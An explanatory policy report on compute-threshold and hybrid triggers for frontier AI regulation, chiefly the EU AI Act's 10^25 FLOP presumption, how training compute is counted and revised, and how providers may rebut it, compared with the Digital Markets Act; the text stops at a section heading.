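# Hybrid triggers for frontier AI regulation: compute presumptions, capability-based designation and revenue tests

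## What a hybrid trigger is and why regulators combine tests

A hybrid trigger is a legal test for deciding which AI models come under strict rules. It combines a threshold for the computation used to train a model with a second criterion, which may be the model's capabilities, its number of users, or its developer's revenue. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the most elaborate example. Some US states have chosen a simpler design, in which the heaviest duties fall only on developers that exceed both a computation threshold and a revenue threshold.

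Lawmakers need a trigger because duties such as testing a model for dangerous abilities are expensive, and the great majority of AI models do not warrant them. Other fields of law use thresholds for this purpose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, gives the example of US banks, which face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve if they have $250 billion or more in assets. A bank's size is only a stand-in for the damage its failure would do. In AI the usual stand-in is training compute, and much of the debate about triggers is over how good it is and what to do when it fails.

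### Training compute

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts step by step as it processes data. For a language model, the data are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps by a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, not the speed at which a computer performs them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the distance a car has travelled.

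Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting operations. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again, so two operations plus four. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under the AI Act's figure of 10^25. Two trillion more tokens would carry it over. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, and for models that use only some of their parameters on any one token, N counts only the parameters in use.

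The same total can also be estimated from the hardware used. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, is rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP per week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take some 53,000 chip-weeks, or about a thousand of these chips running for a year at their full rated speed, which real training runs do not sustain. The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its guidelines for model providers.

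### Why compute became the first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest case for using compute as an "initial filter". They argue that compute is linked to risk indirectly. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, which is its average error at predicting data. Lower loss tends to bring greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risk, partly because a misused model can do more harm and partly because more people come to depend on it. Researchers have documented the link from compute to loss in scaling laws. The links from loss to abilities and from abilities to risk are looser, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

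Compute is a useful trigger mostly because it can be estimated before training starts. A large training run costs millions of dollars, so developers plan it in detail and know roughly how much compute it will take. The law can therefore attach duties to the training itself, such as strong security for a run whose product someone might want to steal. A compute test is also hard to cheat, because a developer that cuts compute will usually end up with a weaker model, whereas it might lower a benchmark score without reducing the ability behind it. Because runs that use more compute cost more, a high enough threshold exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate the chip rental at about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run, based on rental prices they describe as optimistic.

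Heim and Koessler also count it as an advantage that outsiders can check compute. A cloud company knows how many chip-hours a customer bought and could report the number without seeing the model's design. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of verifying them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* rates capability tests as easier to verify than compute, since an outsider may be able to rerun a test but may have to monitor a developer's computing resources to confirm a FLOP count. Heim and Koessler rate compute as easier to verify, because testing takes expertise and access that regulators often lack. Both views can be right, because outside checks on compute are feasible but regulators have not yet built the systems to carry them out.

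### How a compute-only line goes wrong

A false positive is a harmless model that the trigger catches. A developer might use 10^25 FLOP on a badly designed run and finish with a model that cheaper rivals outperform, and a compute-only rule would still impose the full set of duties. The California report points out that models for different kinds of data, such as text and video, currently use vastly different amounts of compute, so a single compute threshold cannot suit them all.

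A false negative is a dangerous model that the trigger misses, and specialised models are the most likely candidates. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the strict rules should cover ESM3, a protein-design model, because it is at the state of the art in its field and could help with certain stages of developing a biological threat. ESM3 was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. This is the paper's argument rather than a regulator's finding, and it works only if a protein model counts as general-purpose. Still, it shows how a compute threshold can be ten times too high to catch a dangerous model in a field where, as Heim and Koessler observe, the evidence for scaling laws is thin and data quality may matter more.

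General-purpose models can also fall below a training-compute threshold. A developer may get better results from a model trained with modest compute by using more compute each time someone runs it, for example by letting it work through a problem at length. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a basic weakness of training-compute figures but still considers them useful for initial screening. In August 2024 Heim and Koessler thought that improvements made after the main training run were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. In June 2025 the California report listed the growing shift of compute from training to use among its reasons for not relying on training compute alone. The later judgement deserves more weight on this point because developers had changed their practice in the meantime.

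A legislature that relies on compute alone can only raise or lower the threshold. Lowering it covers more dangerous models but also more harmless ones, and raising it exempts more of both. To reduce one error without automatically increasing the other, the trigger has to use further information about the model.

### Why not test capability instead

The model's capabilities are the obvious source of that information, since they are more closely tied to the risk. But developers can't test them before training. They can forecast a planned model's capabilities, but Heim and Koessler judge such forecasts highly unreliable, noting how much forecasters disagree. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that developers can reliably establish capabilities only after training. Under a pure capability test, a developer would therefore pay for a training run without knowing which law would apply to the resulting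 model.

The California report calls this the problem of determination time. A legal duty is hard to impose if it requires action before anyone can tell whether it applies. If a developer learns only after release that its model meets the threshold, it is too late to require careful handling of the training data. Even when a model is finished, not all of its capabilities are apparent at once. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's official preamble, acknowledges that the full range may become clearer once a model is on the market.

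Capability tests are still useful, but for these reasons they should come after a compute test. Heim and Koessler would first use a compute threshold to pick out models worth examining, then use capability results to decide which safeguards a model ultimately needs.

### The logical forms

Regulators can combine a second test with the compute threshold in more than one way, and which kind of error changes depends largely on how they combine them. In the table, designation means a regulator's decision that a particular model falls under the rules whatever its training compute. Exemption means a decision that frees a model above the threshold from the rules.

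| Form | The rules apply when | Error it reduces | Error it increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | Compute exceeds the figure | Depends on the figure: a low one reduces false negatives, a high one false positives | The opposite error |
| Compute or designation | Compute exceeds the figure, or the regulator designates the model | False negatives | False positives, if the regulator designates a harmless model |
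| Compute unless exempted | Compute exceeds the figure and the regulator has granted no exemption | False positives | False negatives, if the regulator exempts a dangerous model |
| Compute and revenue | Compute exceeds the figure and the developer earns more than a set amount | False positives, chiefly among small firms | False negatives, when a low-revenue developer builds a dangerous model |

A "compute or designation" test covers a developer that meets either condition, while a "compute and revenue" test covers only a developer that meets both. Designation and exemption add errors only when an official judges badly, so their value depends on the regulator's skill and evidence. Applying a revenue condition doesn't require that skill, but the rule itself excludes some developers that should be covered, and no official can correct those errors case by case.

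The argument for accepting those misses is that compute keeps getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so a fixed FLOP threshold gradually covers developers with less money. California's legislature addressed this kind of concern in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that began with a 10^26 FLOP threshold and, by the time the governor vetoed it, also required the compute to have cost more than $100 million. SB 53, the state's later law, uses the developer's revenue instead of the cost of compute. The California report warns that tests based on company size can overlook firms like DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a very influential model, and that they also cover huge companies that are only experimenting with AI. Adding a compute condition mostly solves the second problem, because such companies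 will rarely train anything near the threshold, but the test can still miss small firms like DeepSeek.

A compute-only trigger has been tried once at national level. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to notify the US government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, to report how they protected those models from theft, and to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, low enough to cover a model of ESM3's size. The Secretary of Commerce could change the thresholds, but the reporting requirement did not depend on a judgement about the individual model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. As of July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, nobody had officially reported a model above the general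 threshold, so the order left almost no evidence on how often a compute-only trigger misclassifies models.

### Rules, standards and the burden of proof

These forms reflect an older choice in law between rules and standards. A speed limit is a fixed rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard that has to be applied case by case. Drivers know the speed limit in advance and a court can apply it easily, but it will sometimes punish a safe driver and excuse a reckless one. A standard fits the circumstances better but requires an inquiry each time and gives less certainty beforehand. Heim and Koessler describe the same trade-off between metrics that are easy to measure and metrics that track risk. They conclude that the cruder the metric, the cheaper and more reversible the duties it triggers should be. They thought the executive order satisfied this principle because it mainly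 required reports.

Under a compute presumption, the law treats a model trained with more than a set amount of compute as covered unless someone shows otherwise. This settles ordinary cases by a fixed threshold and leaves unusual ones open to individual review. The threshold also determines who bears the burden of proof. Suppose it is set at 10^25 FLOP and the evidence about a model's capabilities is inconclusive. If training took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the rules apply because the developer cannot prove that the model should be exempt. If it took 5 × 10^24, the rules do not apply because the regulator cannot prove that the model should be covered.

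Evidence will often be inconclusive. Pistillo and colleagues note that showing a model lacks an ability is far harder than showing it has one. This places a heavy burden on a developer attempting a rebuttal, which means showing that a model above the compute threshold should escape the rules. There is still a fair reason to put the burden on the developer, because it has the model, the training records and the test results, while the regulator starts with none of them.

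The AI Act uses the presumption, the exemption and designation together. Its most heavily regulated class is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model. A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a threshold the Commission can revise. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, must then notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, taking into account its reach, which is how many people or businesses use it. As *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) quotes the Act, the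 provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The provider must also report serious incidents and secure the model and its physical infrastructure. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

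Under Heim and Koessler's principle, a FLOP count is enough to justify requiring evaluation and reporting. It is less clear that it justifies requiring mitigation, and they want the codes of practice under the Act to scale mitigation to what the evaluations find. Lawyers also disagree about what the presumption establishes. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary for classification but not sufficient, because a model must also pose systemic risk as the Act separately defines it. On this reading, a provider could admit that its model is among the most capable and still contest the classification. Under the simpler wording of Recital 111, a model with high-impact capabilities "should be considered to present systemic risks".

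## The compute presumption: what is counted, when it applies and how it is revised

Article 51(2) of the AI Act sets the presumption at 10^25 FLOP and refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. The main explanation of what that word covers is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

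The presumption applies only to general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, because its task is too narrow. A model that does not meet both criteria can still qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks well. The presumption does not cover a model that only forecasts weather, regardless of its training compute.

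### When the provider must notify

Article 52(1), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the requirement or when "it becomes known that it will be met". For most large models, this is known before the requirement is met, because developers allocate their chips before they begin pre-training, the main training run on broad data that gives a model its general abilities. The Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before that run starts, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations.

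A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the total, including after release. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so later training adds to the same count. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP before release and 5 × 10^23 on each later update. The third update brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25, and the presumption then applies to a model that is already on sale.

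The notice must give the estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. Providers file it through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They may attach arguments for an exemption, but doing so doesn't suspend their duties, which begin when the model meets the condition. If a provider doesn't file a notice, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider for not filing. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

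A developer can't report much about a model's danger before training, because there is no trained model to examine. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, therefore suggested that developers send one notice when they finalise their compute allocation, a fuller one when training ends, and another when the model is finished. They wrote the study as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position. They also wanted the notice to include the length of the run, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the basic architecture, so that officials could recalculate the total compute. The Commission's guidelines call for the total and a description of the method, so a developer could comply without giving officials all the numbers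 they need to check the total.

### What goes into the total

Under Recital 111 of the Act, the count includes the work a developer does before release to make the model more capable, whether that is pre-training, fine-tuning or producing synthetic data. Synthetic data are training examples produced by an AI model. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. From this recital, the European Commission's guidelines draw a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines then deal with particular cases.

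| Activity | Counts? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | All compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes | Samples that the developer throws away count too |
| Generating synthetic data that is open to the public | No | It may look the same as any other public data |
| Merging models, or starting from an existing model's parameters | Yes | The compute that trained those parameters carries over |
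| Training a parent model for distillation | No | Distillation trains a new model on a parent model's outputs |
| Training auxiliary models | No | One example is a reward model, which scores answers during training |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | They diagnose the model and don't improve it |
| Research experiments | No, if only people carry the lessons over | Failed synthetic-data trials fall here |

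Under the rule on discarded data, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues use AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, to show how much compute generating data can take. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the parameter updates would have missed more than 99 per cent of the compute. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but language-model developers have begun to use similar self-play methods.

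Merging models can instead make the count too high. If a developer combines two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the presumption applies. Erben and colleagues point out that the merged model's abilities don't grow in proportion to the added compute, and that merging parallel branches of a training run is standard practice at some companies.

They proposed a narrower test for doubtful cases, which would count compute if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state, as self-play does. This test would exclude compute used to generate a private synthetic dataset that could equally be used to train another model, whereas the Commission includes it. They would also have let providers skip detailed tracking of operations that together made up less than 20 per cent of the total. The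 Commission's version counts more of the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it requires developers to keep records of data they generated and never used.

### Models that another company modifies

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The Commission didn't want each of them to take on a model provider's duties, so it set an indicative test under which the modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the presumption also applies to the modified model, and the modifier has to notify the Commission.

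The Commission made the test relative because the compute needed to train on a given amount of new data grows with model size. A model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as much compute, so a fixed threshold would catch modest changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the test mainly forward-looking.

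If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train and can't estimate it, the threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. If training the original actually took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the ordinary threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25, roughly four times as high. Modifiers therefore have a reason to ask the original provider for the figure, although the provider may refuse to share it.

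There also seems to be a gap just below the threshold. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using a further 2.5 × 10^24, or 31 per cent of the original, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. Yet on the indicative test the second company hasn't become a provider, and the first hasn't trained anything above the threshold. The Commission could still conclude that the modification changed the model significantly, because the test is only indicative.

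### Estimating the total: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, shows how the two methods of estimation compare. By the parameter-based rule of thumb, each training token requires 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 = 2.43 × 10^12 FLOP. Erben and colleagues estimate that the model's pre-training used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which at that rate corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

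The hardware-based method ignores the model's design and starts from the chips:

training compute = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed and U their utilisation, the share of that peak they achieved. One of the guidelines' worked examples, for a model trained on Nvidia H100 chips, uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50 per cent. With those values, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 21 million chip-hours, or roughly eight weeks on 16,000 chips.

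Now suppose that the company's logs showed 30 million chip-hours. The hardware method would give 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1.4 times the other estimate. Perhaps the chips averaged only 36 per cent of their peak speed, or perhaps they did work that the parameter formula leaves out. An official who saw both estimates would know to ask what caused the gap. A gap of this size would be unremarkable, since Erben and colleagues found an average difference of about 1.4 times between the two methods across 23 pairs of estimates.

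They wanted providers to report both figures and the regulator to use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. In this example it is about 4.5 × 10^25. The European Commission instead accepts any method that the provider honestly believes is accurate to within 30 per cent, if the provider documents its assumptions. The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a developer can't lower its total by training with less precise arithmetic.

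For Llama 3.1 405B, the choice of method makes no legal difference because every estimate is well above 10^25. But it could determine whether the presumption applies to a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 by one method and 1.1 × 10^25 by the other. The company developing such a model can choose the method, and the Commission's margin gives the company room to defend the lower estimate.

The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP figure covers pre-training alone. Erben and colleagues make what they call an educated guess that supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, added about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1 per cent. For a later model, DeepSeek-R1, about 20 per cent of the compute went to training after the main run, mostly to improve its reasoning. At that share, a developer that uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training would use more than 1.1 × 10^25 in total, so an estimate based on pre-training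 alone would no longer be reliable near the threshold.

### Moving compute out of the count

Any rule for counting compute gives developers a reason to seek the same capability from compute that the rule leaves out. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that developers could use to do this and proposes a correction for each. The paper predates the Commission's guidelines, and some of its advice was for the US executive order that has since been revoked.

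Fine-tuning was the simplest case. They found that it improved a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once it used 14.4 per cent as much compute as the original training. They advised the United States to count fine-tuning compute when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original. The EU already counts all fine-tuning by the provider, and its one-third threshold for other companies is more than twice the one they recommended.

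In model expansion, a developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training it, which takes less compute than training the larger model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20 to 76 per cent and propose that regulators add it back. The range is too wide for that to work well. A model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 6.3 × 10^24 at the low end and 2.1 × 10^25 at the high end, so the choice of multiplier would decide whether the presumption applied. The Commission's rule, which adds the compute used to train the original parameters and ignores the saving, is cruder but easier to apply.

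The Commission left more room for model reuse, in which an existing model helps to train a new one. In distillation, the best-known form, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", which is often larger. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to ten, and they want regulators to allow for this. A student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might then count as 2 × 10^25. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher. They include the compute used to run the teacher to produce private training data, but this is comparatively small. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B generated a trillion tokens for a student, at two operations per parameter per token, the student's total would rise by about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 2 per cent of the compute used to pre-train the teacher.

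The exclusion is defensible because counting the teacher's compute in full would place even a tiny, weak student above the threshold, and the provider of a teacher that is on the market has separate duties for it. The exclusion is harder to defend when a company keeps a powerful teacher in-house and uses it only to train the students it sells. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others. That might cover such a teacher, but the guidelines don't include distillation among their examples.

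The last technique shifts compute from training to inference, which means running the finished model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model given 100 to 1,000 times the usual optimal amount of inference compute can match one trained with about 100 times more compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26. For mathematics and coding, they report that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute replaces 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. They recommend that the United States and the EU take inference into account. The EU total, however, covers only work done to improve the model before deployment, so it leaves out the compute that customers use later. A provider may not know that amount in advance, since it depends on how long each customer lets the model run. The cost also recurs with every use, which makes the technique unattractive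 for a mass-market chatbot but affordable for someone with a single valuable task.

Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure these savings. Building the estimates into the presumption would also remove its main practical advantage, which is that a provider can simply add up the compute it has used. The provider would instead have to estimate how much compute another training method would have used. The estimates look more useful as grounds for examining a model below the threshold than as part of the count.

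### Revising the figure

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a rule the Commission makes under a power given to it by the legislature, and either the European Parliament or the Council can block it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also says the Commission must revise the threshold when technology requires it. However, the Commission judges when a revision is needed, and the article sets no deadline.

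The compute threshold has become dated quickly. According to Erben and colleagues, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a threshold set at the training compute of the largest model would equal only a tenth of the largest model's compute about a year and a half later. Pistillo and Villalobos, using data from the research group Epoch AI, counted around 20 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024.

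Erben and colleagues think the presumption works best if it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, because the present one captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. At 10^26, Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Elsewhere in the study, however, they write that there is no clear answer to where the threshold should be, and that 10^25 may be reasonable if the aim is to cover a broader set of models.

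To keep the threshold current, Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing it twice a year, with an optional extra review after an important development. Each review would look at how many models the threshold captures, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient algorithms have become. They also describe a threshold that adjusts automatically, set for example at one-tenth of the largest known training run. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. Developers rarely publish these totals, but the notices under Article 52(1) should give the Commission many of them. The drawback is that a company's duties would then depend on what its largest competitor did. Erben and colleagues note elsewhere that developers plan several years ahead and need stable rules. As an alternative, they suggest tying the threshold to the overall growth trend, which would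 be less sensitive to a single run.

The main argument for lowering the threshold is that algorithms become more efficient. If a developer can reach a given ability with half the compute, a threshold meant to catch that ability has to fall by half, for example from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24. One argument for raising it is that an ability that was dangerous when only one model had it may matter less once defenders have similar tools and institutions have adjusted. Another is that regulators can examine only so many models properly, and each reduction in the threshold brings in many more.

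These arguments conflict partly because they are based on different purposes for the presumption. Erben and colleagues ask whether it should identify every model at a given capability level or only the first to reach it, to show regulators what is coming. If it is meant to identify only the first models, the threshold should rise with the frontier. If it is meant to cover every model at that level, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. An early draft of California's SB 1047 took the broader approach. It would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, regardless of the compute used to train it. The AI Act is closer to the narrower approach, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission has said that it doesn't read this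 as a fixed level. That definition provides a good case for raising the 10^25 threshold, even though some older models above it may remain as dangerous as they were.

The Commission hasn't yet acted on that case. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), summarising a press report on an internal Commission note, listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to a change. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, dated 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25, and there is no sign of a delegated act changing it.

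Raising the figure would also make designation more important. Erben and colleagues accept an imperfect threshold partly because the Commission can designate a model below it. If the threshold rose to 10^26, the Commission would have to make the case for designating any dangerous model between the old threshold and the new one, whereas today the provider has to argue for an exemption. Yet LexisNexis also reported that the Commission had lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria for 2026, though it was uncertain whether that ruled out adopting them this year.

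## Rebutting the presumption: how a model above the figure is exempted

A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can ask the Commission for an exemption under Article 52 of the AI Act. The article is brief, and the best evidence of how it might work comes from an older EU law on digital platforms, whose rebuttal clause has almost the same wording.

### What the provider has to argue

Under Article 52(2), as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, only the provider may argue for an exemption, and it must submit its arguments with the notification. The arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If they do not meet this standard, Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject them, and the model counts as a systemic-risk model.

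Because providers usually have to notify the European Commission before there is a model to test, the Commission's guidelines accept forecast benchmark results, such as projections from scaling analyses. Heim and Koessler consider capability forecasts highly unreliable, so a provider that wants an early exemption has to rely on weak evidence. A provider whose model crosses the threshold through updates after release can submit real test results.

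Under the guidelines, the provider bears the burden of producing evidence. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The Commission must also give reasons, whichever way it decides. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider's duties continue until the Commission decides, so a delay harms the provider more than it harms the Commission.

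If the Commission grants the exemption, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if it learns that the decision rested on seriously incomplete or incorrect information. The Commission may then reverse its decision. It can also designate an exempted model later.

A provider that fails to rebut the compute presumption has no express right to a later reassessment, even if newer models have since far surpassed its own. Article 52(5) lets a provider request a reassessment after six months, but only if the Commission designated the model under Article 52(4).

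### Which evidence counts

In its guidelines, the Commission asks providers for whatever they know about the model's achieved or expected capabilities, including benchmark results. It also strongly advises them to add technical details, such as the architecture, the number of parameters, how they selected the training data, and the tools the model will use. Officials can use these details to judge whether a forecast of low capabilities is plausible.

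The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. That standard isn't fixed, so a benchmark score that would have put a model among the leaders in 2024 could support an exemption in 2026. The Commission also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore be easier to exempt than one trained with 3 × 10^26, even if their benchmark forecasts are identical.

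The guidelines also set a standard of proof by requiring that the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. That word doesn't appear in Article 52. The Commission seems to have borrowed it from the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), under which a company that meets the standard can get an investigation but may still lose at the end of it. Article 52 has no investigation stage, so here the standard seems to decide the whole case. A strict reader could object that the article demands more, because it requires the provider to "demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risks.

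### Whether a capable model can be exempt

Most of the guidance concerns providers that deny having a highly capable model. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model that lacks those capabilities can't pose systemic risks in the Act's sense.

It is less clear whether a provider can admit that its model is among the most capable and still obtain an exemption. The wording of Article 52(2) suggests that it can, because it covers a model that meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), high-impact capabilities, but presents no systemic risks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise allows a provider to argue that its model is free of systemic risks "for other reasons". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* reads the Act the same way, although the wording of Recital 111 suggests the opposite.

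The guidelines don't give an example of an acceptable "other reason", and they rule out the most obvious one, that the provider has installed safeguards. The European Commission's view is that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks that its provider must keep assessing and mitigating. Safeguards can count towards that duty but aren't grounds for exemption from it. This seems right, because an exemption based on safeguards would remove the provider's duty under the Act to maintain them.

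A provider might instead rely on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to interests such as public health and security. But low reach may not count as a "specific characteristic" of the model, because it depends on customers and can change within weeks. It would also be difficult to show that one of the world's most capable models could not cause serious harm.

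The case is harder if a provider removes all virology from the training data, so that the model lacks dangerous knowledge rather than merely refusing to share it. This lack of knowledge looks like a characteristic of the model, but the Commission could still call the filtering a mitigation, and the model might be able to help with cyberattacks anyway. Until the Court of Justice rules on the point, a provider is safer arguing that its model isn't among the most capable.

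### An example: a translation model

Suppose a company plans to train a translation model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Its simplest defence is that the model is too narrow to count as general-purpose, just as a speech-transcription model is. If the model can only translate, the company has nothing to notify and needs no exemption.

Suppose the model will also summarise documents, answer questions and write simple code. It is then probably general-purpose, and the company has to notify. Based on tests of smaller versions, the company forecasts a score of 45 per cent on a reasoning benchmark where the leading models reach 90, with similar gaps in mathematics and coding. It explains that the model will have little general ability for its compute because four-fifths of the training data are pairs of translated sentences. This is a reasonable case for an exemption, since the mix of training data accounts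 for the low forecast and the compute is only twice the threshold. Promising to sell the model only to translators would do little to strengthen the case.

If the company notifies in March, passes 10^25 FLOP in May and gets its exemption in July, it must comply with the duties for systemic-risk models from May to July. If it later trains the model on large amounts of code and the model's scores approach those of the leading models, it must notify again and may lose the exemption.

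The Commission's guidance on this procedure mentions no provider that has used it. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models but doesn't require a list of exempted ones, so a successful rebuttal might never become public.

### The Digital Markets Act's presumption

The DMA, which the EU adopted in 2022, is the closest tested design. It places fair-competition duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms businesses depend on to reach their customers. The duties apply to particular "core platform services", such as a search engine or a social network. *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024) sets out the three requirements for gatekeeper status and the numerical thresholds that create a presumption that each is met.

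| Requirement | Presumed when |
|---|---|
| The company has a significant impact on the EU market | Its EU turnover was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or its market value was at least €75 billion in the last one, and it provides the same service in at least three member states |
| The service is an important gateway between businesses and users | It had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
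| The company has an entrenched and durable position | The service met both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years |

Article 3(5) of the DMA allows a company that meets all these thresholds to submit "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that, "exceptionally", it isn't a gatekeeper. The Commission can reject the arguments at once if they don't manifestly call the presumptions into question, or open a market investigation if they do.

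Under the DMA's preamble, the Commission is to disregard arguments that the company's conduct is economically efficient. The AI Act guidelines treat safeguards in much the same way. In both cases the Commission first decides who is covered, and considers good behaviour only later, when it checks whether the company has complied.

### The services that escaped

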